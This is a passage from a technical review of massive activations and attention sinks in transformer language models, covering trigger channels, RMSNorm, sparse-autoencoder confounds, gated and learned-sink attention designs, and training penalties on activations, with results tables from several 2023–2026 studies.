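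### One channel as the trigger

The derivation also assumes that SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked this in six models by comparing W_gate x before and after SiLU for first tokens. If SiLU changed nothing, the cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths would both be 1. In LLaMA-2-7B they were 0.97 and 0.81, which Mao and colleagues accept as approximately satisfying the assumption. No other model satisfied it, although DeepSeek-R1-8B came close, at 0.92 and 0.77. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the values were only 0.23 and 0.16.

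Mao and colleagues examined the block's input instead. They fed short sequences of random tokens to LLaMA-3.2-1B, which has 2,048 channels. In one example, the first token's normalized vector had a value of 8.8 in channel 894 and values below 2 in all the others. The four later tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in channel 894, and none developed massive activations.

To test whether channel 894 was the cause, they generated random input vectors and swapped the largest value into that channel. The block then produced massive activations, but it did not when they moved the same value into channel 0 or channel 1742 instead. Drawing the random values from distributions with more extreme maximums raised the largest output from about 40 to about 400.

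A calculation explains why one channel can be enough. Let its value be t, and hold the rest of the vector fixed. If Gⱼ and Uⱼ are the weights that connect this channel to the j-th product, then for large positive t

- SiLU(gⱼ · x) approaches tGⱼ if Gⱼ is positive, and zero if it is negative
- uⱼ · x approaches tUⱼ

The j-th product is therefore about t²GⱼUⱼ if Gⱼ is positive and negligible otherwise. If Dⱼ is the j-th column of W_down, the whole output is about

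F(x) ≈ t² Σⱼ GⱼUⱼDⱼ, summed over the products with positive Gⱼ

In LLaMA-3.2-1B, a single column, number 1417, accounts for almost the entire sum. Its entries are concentrated in the few channels where the massive activations appear. The other five models also each have a trigger channel, but their sums come mostly from two or three columns. In three of the six models, the trigger value must be strongly negative.

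The two accounts are more compatible than the failed assumption suggests. In both, the output grows with the square of the input. For this, SiLU needs to preserve only the few entries of the vector that dominate the output. Mao and colleagues' result would follow from the earlier one if s★ lay mostly along a single channel.

The learned scale factors in RMSNorm may help create the trigger value. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, studied Qwen3-4B, where massive activations emerge in layer 7. In that layer, the RMSNorm before the feed-forward block enlarges the first token much more than the others, because the first token's activity is concentrated in channels with large scale factors. The feed-forward block does most of the amplifying, and the normalization step adjusts how much it amplifies.

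One experiment suggests that the trigger channel matters less in real sentences than in random vectors. Mao and colleagues changed the first token's value in channel 894 and measured how much attention that token received in the next attention block. At its normal value of 8.8, the token received 89% of the attention. This share stayed the same when they lowered the value to zero, and even to −2.5. It fell to about 46% only at −7.5 and below. The other 2,047 channels must therefore be able to sustain the sink on their own. Mao and colleagues leave open why training selects a particular channel as the trigger.

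### From two huge values to a constant key

RMSNorm next turns the spike token into something the attention heads can use. Take a vector with 4,096 channels, with 2,622 in one, 1,547 in another and 0.2 in the remaining 4,094. Its root-mean-square size is

√((2,622² + 1,547² + 4,094 × 0.2²) / 4,096) ≈ 47.6

Dividing by this gives about 55, 33 and 0.004. If the two large values double, they still come out as 55 and 33, and only the small values change, from 0.004 to 0.002. The table repeats the calculation at other sizes:

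| Two large values before RMSNorm | After RMSNorm | The other channels after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 26.2 and 15.5 | 50.8 and 30.0 | 0.39 |
| 262 and 155 | 55.1 and 32.5 | 0.04 |
| 802 and 477 | 55.0 and 32.7 | 0.014 |
| 2,622 and 1,547 | 55.1 and 32.5 | 0.004 |
| 5,244 and 3,094 | 55.1 and 32.5 | 0.002 |

The third row uses the other two massive activations from LLaMA2-7B. If they are in the same two channels at the first period, the period's vector becomes almost identical to the first token's, although its massive activations are less than a third as large.

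Only two channels of a spike token's normalized vector contribute noticeably to its key in each head, so the key is

k ≈ 55a + 33b

where a and b are the weights that the key matrix applies to those two channels (with a change of sign if the activation is negative). The word at that position has almost no influence. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B the vectors of different spike tokens differ before block 4 and point in nearly the same direction after it. Every head therefore has a key that is the same in every text. It can learn queries that match this key and so give the spike token most of its attention by default. The token's value vector is constant for the same reason, which is how the attention block comes to add a fixed vector.

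The calculation also explains why replacing the massive activations with their averages is harmless. If the two activations rise or fall together by 5.5%, RMSNorm removes the change before it can affect any block.

More importantly for the hypothesis, it shows that extreme size has little benefit. At a hundredth of their actual size, the two values already dominate the vector, though the other channels still make up 15% of its squared length. At a tenth, that share is below 0.2%. Real vectors are less uniform than this one, so the necessary size may be somewhat larger. But while values in the hundreds are useful in the forward pass, raising them to the thousands adds almost nothing. If activity had a cost in proportion to its size, shrinking these two activations tenfold would save 90% of their cost and leave the next block's input almost unchanged. Explaining why they still grow so large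 requires looking at gradients and optimizers.

Shi and colleagues argue that a perfectly constant key makes attention less responsive to context. They masked a tenth of the channels entering attention, choosing those with large RMSNorm scale factors. Without further training, a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B improved on five tests by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. These small gains support the argument only weakly, but they suggest that the constant can be less dominant without hurting the model's performance.

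### Large values in networks without attention

In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) report massive activations outside transformers, in a simple feed-forward network with residual connections that classifies handwritten digits and in ResNet18, a standard image classifier. Neither network has attention heads, so attention sinks cannot be the only cause of massive activations.

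They propose that the values make a network robust to adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations of the input designed to cause mistakes. A ReLU unit with weights w and bias b switches on or off where w · x + b crosses zero. The distance from an input x to this boundary is

|w · x + b| / ‖w‖

Suppose w has length 1, with a weight of 0.1 in the channel where x has a value of 3,000. That channel alone puts x about 300 away from the boundary, so a tiny change to x can't move it across. When small changes leave every unit in the same state, the network behaves like a linear function around that input. In all the architectures that Fahradyan and colleagues tested, massive activations, greater distance from the boundaries and greater robustness appeared together during training.

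They then zeroed the largest activations in trained models and measured the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack. In a small GPT model, zeroing the four largest activations reduced this share from 59.4% to 2.0%, while zeroing four random ones left it at 57.3%. But zeroing the four largest also reduced accuracy without an attack, from 63.5% to 26.0%, so some of the lost robustness may reflect general damage to the model.

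Large activations may be useful outside attention by making a model more robust, but robustness does not easily explain extreme values in a pre-norm transformer. RMSNorm caps every entry before a block receives it, so enlarging an activation that is already near the cap barely moves the normalized vector further from a boundary.

### What the values do to interpretability tools

Massive activations also interfere with attempts to understand what a model computes. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each residual-stream vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to a recognizable concept. They usually judge the autoencoder by how much of the variance in the vectors it reproduces, and a direction's importance by how much worse the model predicts text without it.

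Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that both measures can mislead. In the middle layers of the ten language models they studied, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lies along one direction, the first principal component. A few tokens can have this effect. For example, if one token in 128 carries the two largest values from LLaMA2-7B and every other activation is 0.2, those two values supply 99.8% of the average squared length.

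An autoencoder can therefore score well by reproducing this one direction and little else. If the direction holds a share w of the variance and the autoencoder reproduces it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of the rest ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Most of the information about the text should be in the variance outside that direction, since massive activations hardly depend on the text.

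The directions that rank as most important are also mostly the result of chance in training. Delisle and Tan trained several autoencoders on the same model from different random starting points. In the most affected models, an average of about 47 of the 50 most important directions in one run had no match in another, compared with about 27 of 50 directions chosen at random.

This happens because there are many ways to build the same vector. An autoencoder can exactly reproduce a vector of length 10 with one direction aligned with it, at a strength of 10, or with two directions at 60 degrees on either side, each at a strength of 10, whose sideways parts cancel. A standard autoencoder limits only how many directions it uses at once, not how strongly it uses them, so each run learns a different set of partly aligned directions. Removing one of them leaves sideways parts that no longer cancel,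 which harms the model's predictions and makes the removed direction look important.

The solution with two directions has a total strength of 20 instead of 10, so a penalty on total strength should discourage it. Delisle and Tan added such a penalty, the same sum of absolute activities that sparse coding uses, to autoencoders trained on GPT-2. The share of the top 50 directions that recurred between runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active directions and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. The penalty thus removed an arbitrary feature of the autoencoder with almost no loss in performance. The hypothesis predicts a similar result if the language model's own activity is penalized, but this experiment did not test that, because it left GPT-2 and its massive activations unchanged.

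Delisle and Tan's main fix is to subtract the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 directions then recurred. The autoencoders also reproduced the rest of the variance with up to 33.9% less error. In three models that they checked, a standard autoencoder had used about 63 of its 64 available directions on the dominant component for each token with massive activations.

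The problem does not affect every model or layer. In two Gemma 2 models, where the dominant direction holds 70% and 78% of the variance, the top directions recurred about 90% of the time even before the repair. In Pythia-1.4B, the problem disappears at the last layer, where the dominant direction holds only 11% of the variance. Many published autoencoders are mostly unaffected because their developers first normalized the vectors or discarded the most extreme ones. Even after the repair, only about half of a dictionary's directions recur from one run to the next, so massive activations explain the instability of the highest-ranked directions much better than that of the rest.

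## Replacing extreme values with gates and learned sinks, from 2023

If attention sinks exist because softmax gives a head no direct way to add nothing, heads that can do so directly should not develop sinks. Researchers have built several kinds of such heads since 2023. None of these designs penalizes large activations, so they also test the prediction that every network trained without such a penalty develops extreme values.

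### Letting a head output zero

Bondarenko and colleagues proposed two designs together with their account of no-op heads. The first, clipped softmax, stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

clipped softmax(s) = clip((ζ − γ) · softmax(s) + γ, 0, 1)

Here γ is zero or slightly negative, and ζ is 1 or slightly more. With γ = −0.03 and ζ = 1, a weight p becomes 1.03p − 0.03, and clipping sets negative results to zero, so any weight below about 0.029 becomes zero. The paper's BERT models read texts of up to 128 tokens, and spreading attention evenly over 128 tokens gives each a weight of about 0.008. A head can therefore output zero by spreading its attention evenly, without a sink or any gap between scores. Clipped weights also pass back no gradient, which stops training from steadily enlarging the outliers.

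The other design, gated attention, keeps softmax and multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1:

gated attention(x) = sigmoid(G(x)) · softmax(QKᵀ / √d_head) V

Each head has its own G, a small learned function of the current token's vector. In the earlier three-token example, a head with no preference added 2.02. If G outputs −4, the sigmoid is 0.018 and the head adds 0.036 with the same attention weights. In BERT-base, the gates increase the number of parameters by less than 0.009%.

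Bondarenko and colleagues trained three small models with each kind of attention and then rounded them to 8 bits. The table gives perplexity for the two language models and accuracy for the vision transformer (ViT). The largest values come from the outputs of the attention layers.

| Model and attention | Before rounding | Largest value | After 8-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, standard | 4.49 | 735 | 1,294 |
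| BERT-base, clipped softmax | 4.39 | 21.5 | 4.52 |
| BERT-base, gated | 4.45 | 39.2 | 4.65 |
| OPT-125M, standard | 15.84 | 340 | 21.18 |
| OPT-125M, clipped softmax | 16.29 | 63.2 | 37.20 |
| OPT-125M, gated | 15.55 | 8.7 | 16.02 |
| ViT, standard | 80.75% | 359 | 69.24% |
| ViT, clipped softmax | 80.89% | 73.7 | 79.77% |
| ViT, gated | 81.01% | 79.8 | 79.82% |

A further test on BERT supports the no-op account, in which heads need weights of exactly zero, but not exactly one, to add nothing. Clipping only at one (γ = 0, ζ = 1.03) left the largest value at 741, while clipping only at zero (γ = −0.03, ζ = 1) reduced it to 20.

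Clipped softmax made OPT worse, and Bondarenko and colleagues could not explain why. One possible reason is OPT's causal mask, which lets the second token of a text attend to only two tokens, while the last may attend to 512. Evenly spread attention gives each token a weight of 0.5 in the first case and about 0.002 in the second, so no single cutoff suits both.

Gates also worked in larger OPT models, though less completely. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, gating reduced the largest activation from 428 to 67.2 and raised perplexity only from 12.13 to 12.21. Rounding to 8 bits then raised perplexity to 29.95 with gates and to 989.6 without them.

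A gate keeps outliers small only if the network can easily close it. When Bondarenko and colleagues set the gates almost open at the start of training, the models developed strong outliers, much as standard models do. Starting with the gates almost closed kept outliers small but made the models perform worse.

### An extra place for attention to go

Instead of scaling down a head's output, a designer can give its attention somewhere harmless to go. Evan Miller suggested the simplest version in a 2023 blog post, which adds one to the denominator of softmax. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, write it as

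Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (1 + exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ))

Since exp(0) = 1, this is the same as adding a token whose score is always 0 and whose value is zero. Subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change ordinary softmax, because the amount cancels, but with the extra 1 it lowers the tokens' total weight. If all three tokens in the example score −6, their weights add up to 0.007, and the head's output falls from 2.02 to 0.015.

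A more flexible version gives each head its own learned key k′ and value v′, which are the same for every text. With s′ᵢ = qᵢ · k′ / √d_head, the output at token i is

(Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) vⱼ + exp(s′ᵢ) v′) / (Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(s′ᵢ))

The weights thus directly supply the constants that LLaMA2-7B produces with massive activations. Three GPT-2 designs, each trained on about two billion tokens, performed equally well. The standard model and the one with a learned token at the start of every text both developed massive activations. The model with learned keys and values did not, and its heads gave most of their attention to the learned key, even in the first layer.

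Fixing both k′ and v′ at zero turns this design into softmax-plus-one. A GPT-2 model with softmax-plus-one still developed massive activations, and so did one whose heads added a learned constant to their output. Gu and colleagues' small Llama-type models had no massive activations when the extra key k′ was learned and only its value v′ was fixed at zero. The learned key therefore seems to matter more than the learned value, although the two sets of models also differed in other ways.

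One likely reason is that the extra score in softmax-plus-one is fixed at zero. To put 99% of its weight on the extra place in a text of 4,096 tokens, a head must lower every real score to about −12.9. With a learned key, it can raise the extra score instead. OpenAI's GPT-OSS uses a design between the two, where each head learns a number b and exp(b) replaces the 1 in the denominator.

### Which gates remove sinks

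Zihan Qiu and other researchers introduced a finer gate for large language models in 2025. It multiplies each channel of a head's output yᵢ by its own factor, which depends on the token's current vector xᵢ:

ỹᵢ = sigmoid(xᵢW_g) ⊙ yᵢ

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) reports that this gate reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and made training more stable. Alibaba later used it in Qwen3-Next.

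Shangwen Sun and colleagues tested which property of the gate is responsible. They trained models with seven billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, and varied how many gates a model had and what the gates depended on:

| Gate | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Current vector, one gate per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Current vector, one gate per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
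| Current vector, one gate per token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Fixed, one gate per channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Fixed, one gate per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Fixed, a single gate | 10.2 | 44.3% | 1,797 |
| Position in the text | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| The original token embedding | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Giving each head a gate that depended on the current vector almost eliminated sinks at the same perplexity, while fixed gates left nearly all of them. A fixed gate can weaken a head at every token, but a head that matches pronouns to their nouns has to be active at some tokens and inactive at others. Position and the original embedding are poor guides to when the head should be active, because neither contains the information the model has computed from the surrounding text. Shangwen Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks act as makeshift gates and are no longer needed when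 a model has a suitable built-in gate.

The table also shows that massive activations can change in size with little change in sinks. The model with a single gate for all heads and the model with a gate based on the token embedding had almost the same share of sinks, about 31%, but the largest activation was 316 in one and 1,966 in the other. Even the fixed gates roughly halved the largest activation while hardly affecting the sinks.

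Kim and colleagues examined what the channel gate does inside a Qwen model with a billion weights. When many tokens attend to the same sink, they all receive a multiple of the same value vector, which creates a shared pattern across the head's outputs. The gate removed more than 95% of the energy both from patterns that matched the sink and from patterns that did not. After correcting for the overall size of each channel, they found that patterns closely matching the sink kept 74% of their strength, while the others kept 94.5%. The gate therefore mostly shrinks all patterns, with a smaller additional reduction in those that match the sink.

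A gate gives an attention head something like a neuron's silent state. This comparison is an inference, and the gate saves no energy on a chip.

### What remains in gated models

Some released models also use gates or learned sinks. Qiu and colleagues compared four released models in January 2026. Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V3, which have neither gates nor learned sinks, show attention sinks, massive activations and outlier features. Qwen3-Next, which uses gates, has weaker attention sinks, and its largest activation is only 38.5. GPT-OSS, which uses learned sinks, has no attention sinks at real tokens, but measurements of its massive activations conflict. Both Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS still have outlier features.

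The low value in Qwen3-Next can't be due to its gates alone, because the model also uses linear attention in most of its attention layers. Linear attention does not divide the weights by their sum, so a head has no fixed total to distribute. Qiu and colleagues separated the two changes by training models with two billion weights on 120 billion tokens:

| Design | Largest activation | Final loss |
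|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |
| Linear attention | 510 | 1.933 |
| Linear attention and GatedNorm | 110 | 1.929 |
| One-quarter standard, three-quarters linear | 1,800 | 1.926 |
| The same mixture with gated attention | 1,100 | 1.921 |
| The same mixture with gated attention and GatedNorm | 780 | 1.918 |

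Gated attention only halved the largest activation here, but reduced it about twentyfold in Shangwen Sun and colleagues' models. Qiu and colleagues attribute most of what remains to outlier features, which gating the attention heads does not address. Their learning rate was also about 14 times as high, which may partly explain the difference.

No design in the table comes close to 38.5. Qwen3-Next is a much larger model with different training, and the published figure may be an average over layers, in which case some layers could reach higher values.

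### Outlier features as a volume control

Qiu and colleagues explain the remaining outlier features by a limitation of RMSNorm. RMSNorm gives every token's vector the same length, so a block cannot receive a weak signal from one token and a strong signal from another. With an outlier channel, the model can scale all the other channels up or down by changing that one channel. For example, suppose a vector has 4,096 channels, of which one is an outlier and the others are all 1. If the outlier is 64, the root-mean-square size is 1.41 and RMSNorm reduces the other channels to 0.71. If the outlier is 256, it reduces them to 0.24.

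For this to work, the outlier must have little influence on the next block, or the vector would stay just as long. RMSNorm's learned scale factors reduce that influence. Most are close to 1, but in models with outlier features, those for the outlier channels can be as small as 0.006. Division reduces an outlier of 256 to 62, and the scale factor then reduces it to 0.37. In one model with 24.6 billion weights, the outlier was in channel 304, and the scale factor for that channel was unusually small in every layer.

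Qiu and colleagues call this outlier-driven rescaling and see the same mechanism in attention sinks. A sink takes most of the softmax weight, which shrinks the contributions of the other tokens, but it adds little itself because its value vector is small. In both cases, an extreme value matters mainly because it increases the number that normalization divides everything else by.

They tested the idea with two replacements. PreAffine multiplies each channel by a learned number *before* the normalization:

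PreAffine(x) = RMSNorm(λ₁ ⊙ x)

PreAffine multiplies each channel of the residual stream by a learned weight, λ₁, just before RMSNorm. A large λ₁ can turn an ordinary value into an outlier there, so the model no longer has to carry a large value from block to block. In one channel, λ₁ grew to 7.19, while the scale factor after the normalization fell to 0.06. PreAffine lowered the largest activation from 2,800 to 640, but it only moves the outlier from the activations into the weights.

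GatedNorm instead lets the model adjust the volume directly, by adding a small gate after each RMSNorm:

y = RMSNorm(x)
y′ = sigmoid(W₂ swish(W₁y)) ⊙ y

Swish is another name for SiLU. W₁ compresses the vector to as few as 16 numbers and W₂ expands it again, so the gate adds few weights. In the two-billion-weight model, the gate took about 5% more time, reduced the largest activation to 430 and improved the loss. In the larger model, the smallest scale factor rose from 0.004 to 0.73, so the network no longer had to suppress any channel after normalizing.

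A gate with a single number for the whole vector reduced outlier features about as much as one with a number for each channel. This is good evidence for the volume-control account, because a single number can only scale the whole vector up or down. The per-channel gate gave a lower loss, so part of GatedNorm's improvement must come from adjusting channels separately.

More evidence comes from replacing SiLU with a sigmoid in the feed-forward block's SwiGLU. A sigmoid cannot exceed 1, so it is harder for the block to produce large values. In a standard model, this replacement lowered the largest activation from 6,000 to 1,300 but raised the loss by 0.011. In a model with gated attention, it lowered the largest activation from 2,800 to 800 and slightly lowered the loss. SwiGLU's advantage over the sigmoid version may therefore come partly from its ability to produce outliers, which matters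 less when a gate can do the rescaling.

The two replacements behaved very differently under 4-bit rounding. Qiu and colleagues trained versions of the 24.6-billion-weight model on 500 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 11 tests. The 4-bit versions also used SmoothQuant:

| Design | 16-bit score | 4-bit score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated attention | 52.71 | 51.23 | 1.48 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 52.99 | 50.23 | 2.76 |
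| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 54.79 | 53.56 | 1.23 |

PreAffine made the residual stream smoother but made the model more sensitive to rounding, presumably because the outliers reappear just before the normalization. A network can therefore still use extreme values even when the maximum in its residual stream is small.

Qiu and colleagues show experimentally that models use the ability to rescale their vectors when they have it, and that models can do so without large outliers. They do not explain why a network needs this rescaling.

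### Adding a second softmax

If normalization creates the need for extreme values, adding another normalization step might make them worse. Attention residuals, which Moonshot's Kimi team introduced in March 2026, allow a test. Instead of adding up the outputs of earlier layers, each layer takes a weighted average of them, and a softmax sets the weights:

h_ℓ = α₀h₁ + α₁f₁(h₁) + … + α_{ℓ−1}f_{ℓ−1}(h_{ℓ−1}), where the α's sum to one

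A layer that needs nothing from the earlier layers still has to distribute all of its weight among them.

Luo and colleagues added attention residuals to existing models and trained them for another 500 steps. The start token's share of attention rose from 11% to 56% in LLaMA-3.2-1B and from 11% to 50% in Qwen3-0.6B. The largest activation in the LLaMA model was 84.4, compared with 5.2 in a control that received the same extra training without attention residuals. After 8-bit rounding, perplexity was 30.19 instead of 9.85.

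They then used softmax-plus-one for the tokens and the layers, and gave less weight to layers whose heads attended mostly to the extra place. The start token's share of attention dropped to 1% in the Llama model and 0.1% in the Qwen model. The extra place received 22% of attention in the Llama model but only 0.04% in the Qwen model. The Qwen model's sink therefore disappeared without its attention moving to the extra place, which the no-op account does not easily explain.

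These results are tentative. The starting models were trained with ordinary addition, so 500 steps may be too few for them to adapt to a weighted average. The figures for the unmodified Llama model are also surprisingly low, since Mao and colleagues found that its first token received 89% of the attention in one block.

Training from scratch gave a different result for activations. In *Multi-Gate Residuals*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 120 to 770 million weights on about 10 billion tokens. In their comparison of activations, the standard model developed massive activations after the seventh layer, but the model with attention residuals developed no notable ones. Attention residuals also lowered the loss, from 2.621 to 2.592 at the largest size.

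Averaging may explain this. A layer can give little weight to a block that produced a large number, so no later block has to cancel that number. A weighted average also cannot be longer than its longest vector, so outputs cannot build up over many layers. Zheng and colleagues compared activation sizes, which doesn't show whether attention sinks became stronger. So far, the only evidence that attention residuals strengthen sinks comes from models that had the residuals added after their original training.

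### Free activity is not sufficient

Shangwen Sun and colleagues compared standard models with gated ones, keeping all other settings fixed. With one input-dependent gate per head, the largest activation was about 5% of its value in the standard model, and perplexity was the same. The gates added no penalty for large activations, and an indirect penalty from weight decay cannot explain the difference, because weight decay was the same in both models.

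This refutes the strong form of the hypothesis, in which the lack of a penalty is enough to produce activations in the thousands. The weaker form could still be true. In that form, an architecture creates a use for extreme values, and they can grow because nothing penalizes them. This also fits the different effects of different gates. Gates on the heads mostly remove sinks and massive activations, while outlier features shrink much further when the normalization has its own gate.

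But gates must do more than make sinks unnecessary, because training only on long contexts also removed most sinks but made massive activations larger. Kim and colleagues offer one possible explanation, which is that during training a gate also scales down the gradients that flow back through a head to the sink token's value vector.

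## Training with a penalty or limit on activations, from 2024

Gates reduce a model's need for extreme activations but don't penalize them. A more direct test of the hypothesis is to penalize large activations in the training loss, or cap their size, and measure how much worse the model predicts. Most researchers who have done this wanted models that stay accurate when rounded to few bits, so their experiments test the hypothesis only incidentally.

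### Early penalties on activity

Penalties on activity are older than large transformers. Merity, McCann and Socher (2017), in *Revisiting Activation Regularization for Language RNNs*, trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, to predict text and added this term to the loss:

α‖hₜ‖

Here hₜ is the final layer's output vector at step t, ‖hₜ‖ is its length, and α sets the strength of the penalty. On a small collection of text, perplexity fell from 78.4 without the penalty to 73.0 with α = 7, then rose to 74.0 with α = 9. Penalizing the change from one step to the next, ‖hₜ − hₜ₊₁‖, reduced perplexity to 74.1.

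The penalty helped because it kept the network from memorizing a small training set, which is much less of a problem for a model trained on billions of words. It could not have removed massive activations, because it applied to the outputs of an LSTM, each of which is the product of a sigmoid and a tanh and so never exceeds 1 in magnitude. Merity and colleagues did not penalize the network's long-term memory, which has no such bound.

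Nrusimha, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization*, penalized outliers in transformers with a billion weights. They used kurtosis, a measure of how much of a distribution lies in its extremes. For a vector x with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

kurtosis(x) = average of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

(Their version sums the terms instead of averaging them.) A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If one value of size A dominates a vector with d channels, σ² is about A²/d and the average fourth power is about A⁴/d, so the kurtosis is about d, whatever A is. A model can't avoid this penalty by shrinking all its activations together. But the penalty also stops rising once one value dominates the vector, so a value of 10,000 adds no more to the penalty than one of 1,000.

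They applied the penalty to the outputs of the layers' matrix multiplications, not to the residual stream. Other models had limits on the inputs to those multiplications, or simulated 4-bit rounding of the inputs throughout training. The last column gives perplexity after rounding both weights and activations to 4 bits:

| Training | Perplexity before weight rounding | Everything in 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
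| Standard | 23.57 | 113,233 |
| Limits on the inputs | 23.73 | 378 |
| Kurtosis penalty on the outputs | 23.72 | 8,720 |
| Simulated rounding of the inputs | 24.30 | 25.32 |
| Simulated rounding and kurtosis penalty | 24.10 | 24.57 |

The kurtosis penalty alone raised perplexity by less than 1%, but it evidently left enough outliers in the inputs to ruin 4-bit arithmetic. Training with simulated rounding alone moved some of the outliers into the weights, which made the weights harder to round. Adding the kurtosis penalty prevented much of this shift. Ali and colleagues had seen a similar shift in their recurrent networks, where penalizing only the units' outputs increased the signaling between them.

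Timing also mattered. When Nrusimha and colleagues took a finished model with 300 million weights and trained it further with simulated rounding, its perplexity in 4 bits was 16% worse than the original's in 16 bits. Models trained with the rounding from the start learned to work without the outliers. In an ordinary training run, outlier channels appeared early, so a penalty added later has to remove outliers that the rest of the network already uses.

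### A fourth-power charge on the residual stream

Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *TWEO*, charged for large values in the residual stream itself. Their loss is

L = L_task + λ · average of (|A| / τ)⁴

L_task is the ordinary loss, such as the error in predicting the next token. A is an activation in the residual stream after an attention block and the feed-forward block that follows it. The average runs over all channels, tokens, texts and layers. The threshold τ is 3. The weight λ is 0.01 but can also decline during training.

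Nothing abrupt happens at τ. The fourth power makes the charge negligible below it and enormous far above it:

| Activation | (\|A\| / 3)⁴ |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 30 | 10,000 |
| 2,622 | 580 billion |

Averaging reduces these amounts. A text of 4,096 tokens in LLaMA2-7B has 16.8 million activations at each depth, so one activation of 30 would add only 0.000006 to the loss. One of 192 would add 0.01, and one of 2,622 would add about 348 if it were present at every depth, compared with a loss of about 1.7 from predicting text. In practice, the penalty allows a few moderate outliers but rules out a massive activation of the usual size.

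Liang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of several sizes from scratch. These are their results in 16-bit arithmetic, with the largest activation at any time in training:

| Model | Largest activation, standard | Largest activation, TWEO | Perplexity, standard | Perplexity, TWEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 823 | 17 | 20.04 | 18.68 |
| 350M | 24,563 | 19 | 16.77 (collapsed) | 15.18 |
| 774M | 32,361 | 18 | 14.78 (collapsed) | 13.79 |
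| 1.6B | 32,889 | 19 | 13.84 | 12.39 |

Training of the standard model collapsed at two of the four sizes, and the table gives its best perplexity before the collapse. Only the smallest and the largest model therefore allow a fair comparison. In both, the penalty removed the massive activations and *improved* perplexity, by 7% and 10%. (A second set of results gives 18.83 instead of 18.68 for the smallest model, which hardly matters here.)

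The improvement is surprisingly large, because removing merely useless activations should have left perplexity about the same, as it nearly did in Nrusimha and colleagues' models. The penalty may have helped partly by stabilizing training, since two collapses in 16-bit arithmetic suggest that the standard recipe was close to unstable. Liang and colleagues did not test this effect separately.

In five image classifiers, the same penalty reduced the largest activation from 328–6,402 to 22–38, while accuracy rose or fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. In one of these models, Swin-T, the penalty reduced it from 1,556 to 22. Designs that give attention an alternative to sinks reduced it less, to 976 with gates, 811 with softmax-plus-one, and 478 with learned keys and values.

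The models trained with the penalty tolerated rounding well, which implies that their largest activations fell relative to the other values, not only in absolute size. In theory, a pre-norm model could instead have avoided most of the penalty by shrinking its whole residual stream. Liang and colleagues tested rounding by converting the finished models' activations, including the residual stream, to 8 bits with a single scale for each whole grid. Perplexity in the 1.6-billion-parameter model rose from 13.84 to 1,799 after standard training, but only from 12.39 to 12.86 after training with the penalty.

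This is the best evidence so far for the first prediction, that a penalty on large activations should remove them with little harm. It also allows a rough estimate of how much large activations help the model. If the smallest GPT-2 was trained on texts of 1,024 tokens, the usual length for that model, the penalty for one activation of 50 per text would have added about 0.001 to its loss. Its activations never exceeded 17. Either larger activations would have reduced its prediction loss by less than that penalty, or the model could not learn to use them when starting from such small values.

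The second prediction, that massive activations shrink gradually as the penalty gets stronger, remains untested because the main comparisons all use the same penalty strength. In the earlier toy calculation, a fourth-power penalty would make the best size of a massive activation proportional to the fifth root of 1/λ, so a penalty 100 times as strong would shrink it only by a factor of 2.5.

Liang and colleagues also do not report a measure of attention sinks in their main results. The sinks probably remained, since other designs without massive activations still have them, but a penalized model could also have learned another way to keep the output of idle heads small.

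### Are the values an accident of training?

Liang and colleagues argue that extreme activations are a mechanical artifact of training rather than a response to particular inputs. When they fed random noise to a trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, activations above 1,000 still appeared in most layers. When they fed real text to the same architecture with random weights, no activation reached 10.

They also traced one outlier through the weights of an image classifier. If we ignore the nonlinearity, a feed-forward block multiplies its input x by a matrix A and then by a matrix B. One can break A into a set of separate paths, each with an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength s. The k-th output is then

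yₖ = Σᵢ sᵢ (w · uᵢ)(vᵢ · x)

where w is the k-th row of B. A very large output appears when x lines up with one of the input directions and w lines up with the matching output direction. In the block they examined, a single path gave 18.189 × (−9.1847) × (−5.6165) ≈ 938. Including the nonlinearity lowered this to 884, and the model's actual value was 880.

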